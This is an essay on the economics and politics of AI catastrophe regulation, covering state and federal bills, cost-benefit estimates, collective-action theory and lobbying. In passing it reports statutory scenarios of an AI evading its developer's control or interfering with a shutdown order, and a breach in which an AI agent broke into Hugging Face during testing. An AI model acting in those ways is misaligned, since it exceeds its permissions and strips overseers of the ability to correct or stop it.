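# Why protection against unlikely AI catastrophes is underprovided, and what has overcome such underprovision in other fields

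## What counts as a catastrophe-specific AI rule, and as underprovision?

A catastrophe-specific artificial intelligence (AI) rule is a legal duty aimed at very large harms, such as mass deaths or losses in the billions of dollars. Many other AI laws deal with frequent harms to individuals, such as a lending program that treats applicants unfairly or a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice. California, New York and Illinois enacted catastrophe-specific rules in 2025 and 2026, and members of Congress have drafted more. Legislators have three kinds of harm in mind: a model might help someone make a biological or chemical weapon, carry out a cyberattack large enough to cripple hospitals or a power grid, or escape the control of the company that built it.

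No AI system is known to have caused a disaster on that scale. In *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the law firm Baker Botts reviewed the incidents that leading AI companies had recently disclosed and found no widespread deaths and no damage above $1 billion. The rules therefore cost firms money now, and their benefit is that a disaster does not happen. Some scholars and advocates argue that governments will supply too little protection of this kind. Economists call this underprovision, meaning that the supply of a protective measure stays below the level at which one more unit would cost as much as it is worth to everyone affected.

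### How the law defines a catastrophe

Most American drafts borrow their definition from California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, or SB 53. The statute, reproduced in the AGORA archive of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers "frontier models", meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A risk counts as catastrophic if it is foreseeable and material, and if the model would materially contribute to "the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people" or to property losses above $1 billion. Summaries often shorten the casualty threshold to "50 deaths", which omits serious injuries.

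The harm must also come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things: gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carries out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or evades the control of its developer or user. Legislators excluded harm from information that is publicly available elsewhere in much the same form, and harm from lawful activity of the federal government.

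Under these conditions, a cyberattack that a criminal gang directs itself, using a model as its tool, seems to fall outside the second route because humans are overseeing the conduct. Slow damage that builds up over thousands of small events also seems to fall outside it. In one of the earlier articles on catastrophic AI risk and regulation, the legal scholar Noam Kolt (2024) considered a wider class of harms, including the manipulation of public information and the weakening of political institutions. The statutes do not cover those harms.

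The threshold for the number of victims changed as legislators negotiated. An analysis by a California State Assembly committee describes an earlier version of SB 53 with a threshold of 100 people and compulsory audits from 2030. A later Assembly analysis gives the threshold as 50, and the audit requirement did not become law. New York's threshold also fell. The version that the governor signed in December 2025 set "critical harm" at 100 deaths or $1 billion, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The final version, which she signed in March 2026, uses California's wording, "more than fifty people", according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The figure looks like a convention that legislators could agree on rather than a point at which the risk itself changes.

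Federal drafts mostly keep the convention. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July 2026, repeats the thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion almost word for word. It adds cyber weapons to the first route, which would bring in at least some attacks that humans direct. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models and would itself come under such a law, recommends California's definition in its *Advanced AI Framework* (2026). The framework also lists automated research and development as a fourth risk, on the ground that AI systems doing research could speed up the other three dangers.

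The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Representative Ted Lieu introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives the same month, sets a much lower threshold. Unintended conduct by an AI system counts if it causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage. Some events count even if they cause no damage, including a system interfering with a lawful instruction to shut it down or pursuing a goal its developer or operator did not intend. The bill therefore covers failures that are much smaller than a catastrophe but might precede one.

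### The kinds of measure

The most common kind of rule requires a published safety plan. Under SB 53, a developer with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must write, publish and follow a plan that explains how it decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, what it does about that risk, and how it guards the model's weights (the numerical parameters needed to copy the model). Each company, rather than the state, sets the level of safety by choosing its own thresholds, and it breaks the law if it departs from its plan or makes materially misleading statements about it. The FRONTIER Act would let a federal official set minimum requirements for developers' safety plans.

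California allows 15 days to report an AI incident to the government, while Illinois and New York allow 72 hours, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The definition of an incident matters at least as much as the deadline. In California, a loss of control is reportable only if it causes death or bodily injury. The FRONTIER Act would drop that condition, so a loss of control would be reportable even if nobody was hurt. A Canary Institute commentary, *Congress moves at tech pace*, welcomes the change but objects that the bill gives the office receiving the reports no power to investigate them, such as by issuing subpoenas or demanding documents.

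Illinois is the only one of the three states to require outside audits, every year from January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of the FRONTIER Act distinguishes two kinds of audit. A compliance auditor checks whether a company has followed its own plan, so a company with a weak plan could pass every year. A licensed "independent verification organization", which only the very largest developers would have to hire, judges whether the company's precautions are good enough.

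Liability makes whoever caused a harm pay for it, and the fear of having to pay helps deter harm beforehand. The state laws rely on fines instead. In Illinois the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the law gives private citizens no right to sue. A draft by Senate negotiators, which Stan described in September in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026), goes further and would place AI firms under a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions. Such a duty might close a gap identified by an analyst at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. An employer is liable for wrongs its staff commit in the course of business, but on the analyst's reading of current law, it is not liable in the same way when an AI agent does the same thing.

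An emergency power lets someone halt a model. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use if the Secretary found an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would lapse after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding. Lieu's bill would give the Department of Homeland Security a similar power, but only after an incident. According to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*, Anthropic's draft bill of autumn 2026 would require the Commerce Department to ask a federal judge to halt a model, and would forbid every other agency to act against a model on its own.

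The last kind of measure is public research and response capacity, which taxpayers fund and which places no duty on developers. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* describes a longer draft, from which the FRONTIER Act grew, that would give the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation a statutory basis and a budget. Anthropic lists disease surveillance, stockpiles and hardened infrastructure, and says these take years to build and nobody can improvise them in a crisis. Such capacity protects people regardless of which model, company or country the threat comes from. It is also easy to leave out of a bill. In its commentary, the Canary Institute observes that the FRONTIER Act would create a new office to run the whole scheme but appropriate no money for it.

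### Four ideas from economics

A public good benefits everyone, whether or not they paid for it, and one person's use does not reduce what is available to others. For example, a system that detects new pathogens early protects people who paid nothing for it, and protecting one person leaves no less protection for others.

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on someone other than the person whose decision produced it. If a model takes down a hospital's computers and the developer pays none of the hospital's losses, those losses are an externality. Kolt argues that safety work in AI companies is weak because firms race to match their rivals' performance and are unlikely to bear the social cost of the harms their products cause.

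Free riding means enjoying a benefit while leaving others to pay for it. A company free rides when it waits for a rival to fund research on detecting deceptive models and then uses the published results.

Expected loss is the probability of a loss multiplied by its size. A 1-in-1,000 chance each year of a $100 billion disaster is an expected loss of $100 million a year.

Suppose, using invented figures, that the yearly chance of a $100 billion AI disaster is 2 in 1,000, and that a precaution costing $20 million a year would halve it. The expected yearly loss falls from $200 million to $100 million, so the precaution is worth $100 million to society, five times its cost. Now suppose that the developer would bear only $5 billion of the damage, because it would be bankrupt beyond that point. Its own expected loss falls by only $5 million, so it will not spend the $20 million. The public will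 not readily make it do so either, because the gain divided among some 340 million Americans is about 30 cents each. In symbols, if a precaution costs c and lowers the probability of disaster by Δp, society gains from it whenever Δp × L > c, where L is the whole loss, but the developer gains only if Δp × F > c, where F is the part of the loss that the developer would pay. A precaution is underprovided when it meets the first condition and nobody takes it.

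By the same arithmetic, society would be worse off with a second precaution that cost another $20 million and cut the expected loss by only $15 million. Some risk remains even at the right level of protection, so the existence of danger does not prove underprovision. The cost c must also include the benefits lost while a rule delays the technology.

The FRONTIER Act puts something close to expected loss into law. It treats precautions as adequate if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the "probability and magnitude" of both. This test is looser than the economist's, because a model with $50 billion of benefits and $200 million of expected loss passes even if its developer skipped a $20 million precaution that would have halved that loss. Expected loss also has a weakness, since someone must supply the probability. Kolt argues that conventional risk analysis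 encourages officials to dismiss dangers that seem improbable or are hard to quantify, and he would have regulators give extra weight to the worst outcomes.

### Underprovided, unpopular, badly designed or little discussed

A measure can be popular and still be underprovided. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll from the November 2026 midterm elections in which 56% of voters called AI and data centers a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress. The question combined AI with data centers, and voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centers, so the figure may reflect local anger about construction more than fear of catastrophe. It still suggests that the public cares about AI.

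The rules are also widely discussed. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a new House caucus on AI safety with more than two dozen members, and reports that Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act and might go ahead without her Republican co-author. At the end of that month, Congress had passed neither her bill nor Lieu's. One would expect many drafts and no federal statute if the problem is supply.

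Bad design is a separate complaint, and people who make it may share a rule's aim. The Cato Institute analyst accepts that frontier models carry risks and wants the threshold for government action to be as clear-cut as possible, but objects to letting any official shut down a model without first persuading a judge. Counting laws is also a poor way to measure protection, because a rule can pass and still fail to cover the cases it was meant for. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) highlights a provision of Lieu's bill under which an incident counts only if it occurs outside structured testing. The breach that preceded the bill, in which an agent built on OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, began inside such a test.

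Underprovision is a claim to be tested, and it could be false. The risk may be smaller than advocates of rules believe, in which case present efforts may be enough. Companies may also take precautions without being required to. The California legislature's findings in SB 53 acknowledge that the major developers already published safety plans voluntarily, though not all reported consistently or in enough detail. The theory also has to account for the three states that did legislate. None of their laws existed when Kolt complained that American and European proposals mostly addressed immediate harms.

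Those who expect underprovision point to five causes. The costs of a rule fall on a few developers with the money and motive to resist it, while its benefits are spread so thinly that hardly anyone campaigns for them. A disaster that has not happened leaves no survivors or bereaved families to form a constituency, a group that sees its own interest in a policy and organises to press for it. Politicians face elections before prevention shows results, and voters cannot see the catastrophe a politician averted. Private insurers, who in other industries can require precautions as a condition of cover, will not insure the largest losses, and a lawsuit cannot recover more than a bankrupt company owns. Finally, each country benefits from other countries' precautions, so it has reason to leave the expense to them.

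## How much would protection against an AI catastrophe be worth?

These five causes would explain a shortfall in protection, but to show that there is one, someone has to estimate what protection is worth and compare that with what governments and firms now provide. Economists have a method for making that estimate, because agencies that regulate road safety and air pollution routinely have to decide how much to spend to save a life.

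### The value of a statistical life

Suppose 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to lower their own chance of dying this year by 1 in 10,000. Together they would pay $10 million, and on average one fewer of them would die. Economists call that $10 million the value of a statistical life. It is a way of valuing small reductions in risk, and does not put a price on any particular person. Researchers estimate it by asking people what they would pay, or by observing how much extra employers pay for dangerous work and what buyers spend on smoke alarms and bicycle helmets. The US Department of Transportation used $11.8 million for 2021, with a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million, according to Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*

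If we round the value of saving one life to $10 million, cutting a person's risk of death by 0.1 percentage points (1 in 1,000) is worth $10,000. Doing so for all 330 million Americans is worth $3.3 trillion, more than a tenth of annual US economic output. To break even, every $1 trillion spent must save 100,000 lives on average, which means lowering each American's risk of death by about 0.03 percentage points.

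The method works best for small changes in risk, since people trade those against money in ordinary life. By the same arithmetic, removing a 1% risk of death would be worth $100,000 per person, which is more than annual US output per person (about $85,000). Few people have faced a choice like that, so the figure is an extrapolation.

### Two estimates

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) applied this reasoning to the risk that AI kills everyone. He starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of gross domestic product (GDP) in lost economic activity when faced with a mortality risk of about 0.3%. Many experts put the risk from AI at least that high, so he asks how much people would pay to reduce it if they were purely selfish and gave no weight to future generations.

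In his model, people divide their income between consumption and safety for a period of about ten years, and at the end of it the catastrophe either happens or does not. The probability of extinction after spending x is

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

where δ₀ is the risk with no spending, φ is the share of that risk that money can remove, and α measures how quickly money removes it. In the baseline case δ₀ is 1% and φ is one half, and Jones sets α so that spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade. If the starting risk is 0.5%, the answer falls to 8.3%. Jones also ran the model 10 million times with randomly drawn assumptions. Spending averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the runs, but in 33.1% of them the best amount was zero.

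These shares are hard to reconcile with the value of life that Jones starts from. His baseline spending lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%, which is worth about $33,000 a head at $10 million a life. Giving up 15.8% of $85,000 for ten years costs about $134,000. The mismatch appears to arise because the model measures the value of a life in years of consumption but counts ten years of spending as one. If each year of spending is counted as a year, the baseline case fails the model's own test of whether spending is worthwhile. Spending a whole year's GDP would cut the risk by a quarter of a percentage point, which is worth about $25,000 a head, less than a third of the cost. Jones's opening calculation still holds, and removing a 1% risk entirely would justify spending on the scale he describes. The model's percentages are much less reliable. Jones told Gilson (2026) that he could not say exactly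 what the right number was.

Shulman and Thornley consider a specific list of measures and aim to show that ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports far more spending on protection against catastrophes, without the contested premise that it would be an overwhelming moral loss if future generations never existed. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people. They use the philosopher Toby Ord's risk estimates for the next century (10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for nuclear war) to calculate that the average American has about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next decade.

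Their package would cost less than $400 billion over ten years, and they judge that it would lower the probability of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. Since such a catastrophe would kill at least 5 billion people, or at least five-ninths of the world's population, each American's risk of dying in one would fall by 0.055 points, which would save 181,500 American lives on average. Those lives are worth $646 billion if each is valued at only $7 million and the total is discounted at 7% a year, as though every benefit arrived at the end of the decade. About $517 billion of that benefit would go to Americans alive today.

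Most of the money would go to pandemic defences, including a network for detecting new pathogens in wastewater. AI safety and governance would get up to $10 billion. The total is therefore weak evidence of whether the AI part is worth its cost. The 0.1-point reduction is also a judgment, which Shulman and Thornley illustrate but do not measure.

The package would deliver about 0.14 points per $1 trillion, above the break-even rate of 0.03, while the first trillion in Jones's baseline would deliver about 0.012, below it. Jones assumes about a 1% danger from AI in the coming decade, roughly what Ord's century-long estimate implies for a decade, but he assumes that spending is much less effective. The two estimates differ more than tenfold, and neither is based on the record of an actual safety programme.

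### What governments spend

The main federal body for testing advanced AI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. That is about three cents per American. A bill that the House science committee approved unanimously would provide $20 million a year. Its sponsor, Representative Obernolte, thinks the center will need closer to $100 million. He proposed that amount in committee but withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew the right figure. In July 2026 the government pledged $5 billion to promote the use of AI in scientific research (Kovac 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*).

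Britain spends more, with over £415 million for AI security in its October 2026 budget. techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026) lists the main items: £165 million for biosecurity, £120 million for the AI Security Institute, which tests leading models before release, and £130 million for cyber defence. The budget also set aside £40 million for a unit to investigate rogue AI agents, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026). The institute's extra £120 million was worth about $161 million, using the conversion in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. If each life is valued at $10 million, that money would pay for itself by saving about 16 people.

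Public budgets pay for only part of the existing protection. Developers also fund their own safety work, and the state laws require them to plan for catastrophes at little cost to taxpayers. But 1% of US GDP, the level Jones thinks most of his scenarios justify, would be about $280 billion a year, or 28,000 times CAISI's budget. That gap is so large that the budget could be too small even if most of the doubts about his model are right.

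American officials seldom make this comparison. The White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs checks the costs and benefits of rules that agencies propose, but it has little influence over which rules they propose. Livermore (2022), in *Catastrophic Risk Review*, argues that this arrangement suits car safety, where an established agency with a clear mandate keeps producing rules for the office to check. It works badly for catastrophes, because the serious mistake there is usually failing to act, and nobody has to write a cost-benefit analysis of a rule that no agency proposed. Courts do not correct this either, since they rarely overturn a decision because the agency could have done something more useful.

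Livermore proposes that the office lead a regular review of catastrophic risks, with public comments, and recommend rules, research funding or new laws where the benefits exceed the costs. There are precedents for this under two presidents. Under George W. Bush, the office sent "prompt letters" urging agencies to take up worthwhile measures they had neglected, and under Barack Obama, agencies had to search their existing rules for ones worth changing. Livermore warns that the office is already short of staff and would need more money to do the review.

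### Reasons to doubt the sums

Both estimates depend on the probability of an AI catastrophe, which nobody can calculate from past events. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. Shulman and Thornley acknowledge that in an earlier survey researchers' answers changed implausibly after small changes to the wording. There is better evidence for the pandemic part of their package, because pandemics as bad as Covid-19 have come about once a century. Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, so lowering the yearly chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would be worth $32 billion a year.

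*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that the difficulty is more than missing data. A regulator assessing a new drug may not know how often it will damage the liver, but knows what liver damage is and what it costs. Nobody has yet thought of some of the disasters advanced AI could cause, so nobody can assign them a probability, and insurers are reluctant to set a price for the same reason. The paper suggests that one group write detailed accounts of possible catastrophes and that a separate group of underwriters estimate the likelihood and cost of each. US terrorism insurers already do part of this. For a 2024 exercise, the government asked them to estimate their losses from an imaginary radioactive car bomb at a named street corner in Atlanta. Such exercises can correct exaggerated fears as well as complacency, since a vague scenario often looks less likely once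 someone has to fill in the steps, but the resulting estimates are still judgments rather than observed frequencies.

Spending might also achieve little. Money for testing helps only if the government can hire people who know how to test, and Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told Congress that such experts can easily earn more in private companies. An evaluation may also find a danger that nobody knows how to fix. In Jones's runs with zero spending, the risk is small and money does little to reduce it, and correcting the units would add many more such runs. In his formula, however, the first billion dollars lowers the risk by almost the same amount as the hundredth. If a few basic precautions are still missing, as one might expect in a new field with small budgets, the first billion should lower the risk far more than the hundredth.

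A rule that slows AI down also delays its benefits. If the delay cost the United States 1% of one year's GDP, or $280 billion, the rule would have to lower each American's risk of death by about 0.0085 percentage points to be justified. Any lives that earlier medical advances would have saved also count against the rule, at the same $10 million each. In earlier work, Jones found that people might rationally accept fairly large risks from AI if it also reduced mortality. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs* adds economic growth from sources other than AI to his model, which weakens the case for accepting high risk because people who wait still get richer. The economist and politician Andrew Leigh reports in a lecture, *The economics of human extinction* (Australian Treasury, 2026), that in some versions of a model by Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner, people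 would prefer that nobody develop transformative AI at all. The objection about delayed benefits hardly applies to spending on disease surveillance or a testing center.

Finally, AI is not the only possible catastrophe. *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) shows that a society can be right not to prevent a catastrophe even when preventing it, considered by itself, is worth more than it costs. In the paper's example, two disasters are certain to come, and each would halve future consumption. People would give up 40% of their consumption to prevent one of them, but only 60% to prevent both, because each further sacrifice hurts more as they get poorer. Suppose prevention costs 35% of consumption per disaster. Preventing either disaster alone is then worth the cost, but preventing both leaves people worse off than preventing one, because after paying to prevent the first, they would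 give up only a third of their remaining consumption to prevent the second, which is less than it would cost.

The example also shows an opposite effect, in which a second disaster raises what people would pay to prevent the first from 33% to 40%, since consumption matters more to people who expect to be poor. Martin and Pindyck add that the ordinary rule still holds for projects that are small relative to the economy and not too numerous. Their argument therefore counts against spending a sixth of GDP on AI safety when other dangers also require spending, but it has almost no bearing on whether CAISI should receive $10 million or $100 million.

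### Weitzman's fat tails

In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), the economist Martin Weitzman reached a much stronger conclusion about catastrophes in general, using climate change as his example. He argued that probability distributions for rare disasters tend to have fat tails, meaning that the chance of extreme outcomes falls more slowly than exponentially as the outcomes get worse. This is because experience contains too few extreme events, if any, to settle how likely they are. An honest forecaster has to allow for that ignorance, which moves probability towards the extremes.

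An extra dollar is worth more to someone who has lost nearly everything, and in the standard models its value grows without limit as consumption approaches zero. Whether the expected loss is finite then depends on how quickly probability falls as harm grows. Suppose each tenfold increase in harm is 20 times less likely than the one before. Each contribution to the expected loss is then half as large as the last, and the total is finite. If each increase is only five times less likely, each contribution is twice as large as the last, and the total grows without limit. In Weitzman's "dismal theorem", harm grows faster than probability falls, so the expected benefit of saving something for the bad future is infinite. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis then breaks down, since it would justify almost any sacrifice today.

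Nordhaus (2010) replied that the theorem holds only under limited conditions on the uncertainty and people's aversion to risk. An infinite value would also be useless for setting budgets, because it would apply equally to pandemics, nuclear war and AI. Weitzman avoids infinity by capping the loss, using something like the value of a statistical life for civilisation as a whole, and he accepts that the results then depend heavily on the cap. Weitzman (2011) wrote that he was far more committed to the basic ideas than to the particulars of his model.

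If one counts only people now alive, the loss from an AI catastrophe has a natural cap. The death of every American, at $10 million each, is a loss of $3.3 quadrillion. Weitzman's practical advice not to leave out the worst outcomes merely because they are improbable still applies below that cap. A 1-in-1,000 chance of a million deaths is an expected loss of 1,000 lives, while a 1-in-100,000 chance that all 330 million Americans die is an expected loss of 3,300. The rarer event therefore deserves more of the budget if precautions against each are equally effective.

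### When would present spending be enough?

In Jones's model, the best amount to spend is zero if the product of three numbers is below 1: the share of the removable risk that spending a year's GDP would eliminate, the number of years, and the value of removing all of the removable risk, measured in years of GDP. His baseline gives 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. Lowering the starting risk from 1% to 0.1% gives 0.3, and making the spending five times less effective gives 0.6, so either change removes the case for spending. The units seem to go wrong at the factor of ten, and without it even the baseline falls to 0.3. The case for spending whole percentages of GDP on AI safety would then need either a higher risk or more effective measures than Jones assumes.

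Actual budgets need to achieve much less to be worthwhile. Raising CAISI's funding from $10 million to $100 million would cost $90 million a year, which is worth paying if it saves nine American lives a year on average. The table shows how much the extra money would have to reduce the yearly probability of disasters of different sizes to be worth spending, counting deaths alone.

| American deaths in the disaster | Value at $10 million each | Reduction in yearly probability needed |
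|---|---|---|
| 50 | $500 million | 18 in 100 |
| 10,000 | $100 billion | 9 in 10,000 |
| 1 million | $10 trillion | 9 in 1 million |
| 330 million | $3.3 quadrillion | 1 in 37 million |

For a disaster near the 50-person threshold in the state laws, a reduction of 18 percentage points a year is implausible, so the extra money would be justified only if it prevented several such events or larger ones. For a disaster that kills a million people, whether the money is justified depends on the starting risk. If the yearly chance is 1 in 10,000, the larger budget must remove 9% of that risk to be worthwhile. If the chance is below about 1 in 110,000, even removing it completely would not justify the money. Someone who thinks $10 million is enough must therefore believe either that disasters on this scale are about that unlikely, or that another $90 million of testing would do almost nothing to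 prevent them.

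## Who pays for the rules and who gains?

Even when a precaution is clearly worth its cost, someone has to persuade legislators to require it, and often nobody does. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that size explains much of why some groups with a common interest organise and others do not.

### Olson's argument

Many political scientists had assumed that people who share an interest will act together to further it. Olson reached a different conclusion from four premises:

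1. People and firms compare what a contribution costs them with what it brings them.
2. The group wants a public good, so its members can free ride.
3. In a large group, each member gets a tiny share of the gain, and one member's contribution barely changes the chance of success.
4. Nobody can force members to contribute, or reward contributors with something others do not get, such as a professional journal or cheap insurance.

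Each member of a large group then does better by leaving the work to others, and because they all reason this way, little gets done. In a small group, one member may gain enough to justify paying the whole cost alone. If the good is worth V to the whole group and costs C, a member who receives a share s of that value will buy it without help whenever s × V > C. Olson called a group with such a member "privileged".

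Suppose a rule lowers the yearly chance of a $1 trillion AI disaster by 1 in 10,000. The rule is worth $100 million a year, or about 30 cents to each of 330 million Americans. Complying costs five firms $10 million a year each, or $50 million in total, so society gains a net $50 million a year.

One of the firms considers a $2 million lobbying campaign that would raise the chance of defeating the rule by 25 percentage points. The campaign is worth $2.5 million to that firm in the first year alone, so the firm will pay for it even if the other four contribute nothing. A citizen who spends half an hour writing to a legislator would gain 30 cents a year if the letter were certain to decide the matter, and practically nothing if it improved the rule's chances by one in a million. The public could outspend the firm if everyone gave two cents, which would raise $6.6 million, but each contribution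 would cost more than that to collect.

### Testing the premises

Citizens would have little reason to speak up even if they had more at stake. Suppose the rule instead lowered everyone's yearly risk of death by 1 in 100,000. If a life is valued at $10 million, that reduction is worth $100 to each person and $33 billion to the country. Yet a letter with a one-in-a-million chance of changing the outcome would have an expected benefit to its writer of only a hundredth of a cent. People may therefore value protection highly and do nothing to get it.

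The assumption that citizens are self-interested is weaker. A citizen who cares about everyone's gain would count the whole $50 million, so a one-in-a-million chance of securing it would be worth $50, a fair return on half an hour. A few public-spirited people would probably contribute a great deal, and a single rich donor can pay for the staff and lobbyists that millions of beneficiaries will not fund.

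The gain is also shared unequally. If electricity companies would bear 5% of the trillion-dollar loss, the rule is worth $5 million a year to them, and they already have a trade association that could lobby for it. In *Generative Influence*, a study for the advocacy group Public Citizen, Tanglis and O'Grady (2026) counted 38 lobbyists who worked on AI issues in 2025 for the Edison Electric Institute, which represents electric utilities, and 28 for the American Hospital Association. The count does not cover what they asked for, and both industries have more immediate interests in AI than catastrophe, such as the power demand of data centers and the use of AI in medicine.

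### Wilson's four kinds of politics

Olson's argument concerns one group at a time. The political scientist James Q. Wilson, in *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), considered both those who pay for a policy and those who gain from it, and distinguished four cases. The AI examples in the table are not Wilson's.

| Kind of politics | Who pays | Who gains | Example from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client | Many | Few | Subsidies for companies that build data centers |
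| Interest-group | Few | Few | Making developers pay publishers for training data |
| Majoritarian | Many | Many | Taxpayer-funded testing of models |
| Entrepreneurial | Few | Many | Compulsory safety plans and audits for developers |

Most catastrophe-specific rules belong in the last row. Wilson thought such rules could pass only with the help of a policy entrepreneur, meaning a politician, official or advocate who takes up the cause of an unorganised public.

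Public testing is different because taxpayers bear the cost, so it would probably meet little organised resistance and attract little organised support. This roughly matches the record of CAISI, the federal testing center. A committee voted unanimously to increase its funding, but its budget stayed flat.

### What compliance costs

The example assumed that each firm would pay $10 million, but there are few published estimates of the real figure. A California Legislature analysis of SB 53 lists costs to the state, including an "unknown but potentially significant" amount for enforcing whistleblower protections. The European Union's code of practice for developers of general-purpose models does not estimate the cost of compliance either. According to *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act*, the code states only that assessing and reducing systemic risks "merits significant investment of time and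 resources".

The same article reports an official German estimate from 2024 of roughly $600,000 to get started and $100,000 a year after that for one "high-risk" system. That category of European law includes software for screening job applicants, so the estimate is a poor guide to the cost of a frontier developer's duties. Still, $600,000 is 0.12% of the $500 million in yearly revenue at which California's main duties begin. If frontier duties cost ten times as much, they would take 1.2% of the smallest covered firm's revenue in the first year. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) reports that the American AI market generated $41 billion in 2025, and the $50 million in the example is also about 0.12% of that.

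Official estimates of compliance costs may be too low. *How much might AI legislation cost in the U.S*, an essay from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, calls them "notoriously unreliable". It reports that ChatGPT, Claude and Grok consistently predicted a much heavier burden than the official estimates when asked to play compliance officers at companies facing new California privacy provisions and a federal reporting rule. These predictions are not observed costs, and the surest check would be what developers have spent under SB 53.

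A delayed release could cost far more than the paperwork. The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed would have forbidden a company to release a model if its own tests found an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", according to Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*. There seems to be no published estimate of what that would have cost. At the 2025 rate, sales in the American market are about $3.4 billion a month. If a rule delayed new models by a month and developers lost a tenth of that month's sales, the loss would be $340 million, nearly seven times the compliance cost in the example and more than three times the rule's benefit.

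Some of that loss would not be a loss to society. If one developer has to wait, some of its customers will buy from a rival, and others will make do with an older model. Customers who go without something useful lose, and so does the developer, which has reason to fight over all its lost sales, including those that move to a competitor. PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026) cites a Financial Times finding that rules on releasing new models were a main subject of lobbying in mid-2026. The government had just halted the launch of Anthropic's Fable model over cybersecurity concerns.

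### Who lobbies

Between July and September 2026, Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI models, spent $2.15 million on federal lobbying, Anthropic $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million. These figures, which total $5.79 million, are the companies' own declarations, as reported in Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) puts the total at about $7.5 million, and Infobae attributes the difference to accounting methods. By POGO's count, the three companies spent 61% more than in the same months of 2025.

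It is impossible to tell how much of this lobbying money went on catastrophe-specific rules. OpenAI listed safety oversight and cybersecurity tests of frontier models, but also copyright, while Nvidia listed 6G networks and export controls, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records* (2026). Filings also do not show which side a company took, as Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) cautions. That matters for Anthropic, which has itself proposed catastrophe-specific legislation. Its lobbying spending comes to about $8.4 million a year, which would make little sense if the only aim were to avoid $10 million of paperwork. Larger matters must be at stake, and for Anthropic these include export controls and safety standards, which Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026)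 highlights among the subjects of the company's spring lobbying.

Corporate interests dominate AI lobbying overall. Tanglis and O'Grady found that 3,570 people, about a quarter of all federal lobbyists, worked on AI issues at least once in 2025. Many had several clients, making 6,110 lobbyist-client pairs. Companies and their trade groups were the clients in 82% of these pairs, and unions, universities and advocacy organisations were the clients in the rest. But the study counted any filing that mentioned AI, data centers or autonomous vehicles, and most of the corporate lobbyists worked for firms outside the technology sector, so few of them can have dealt much with catastrophes.

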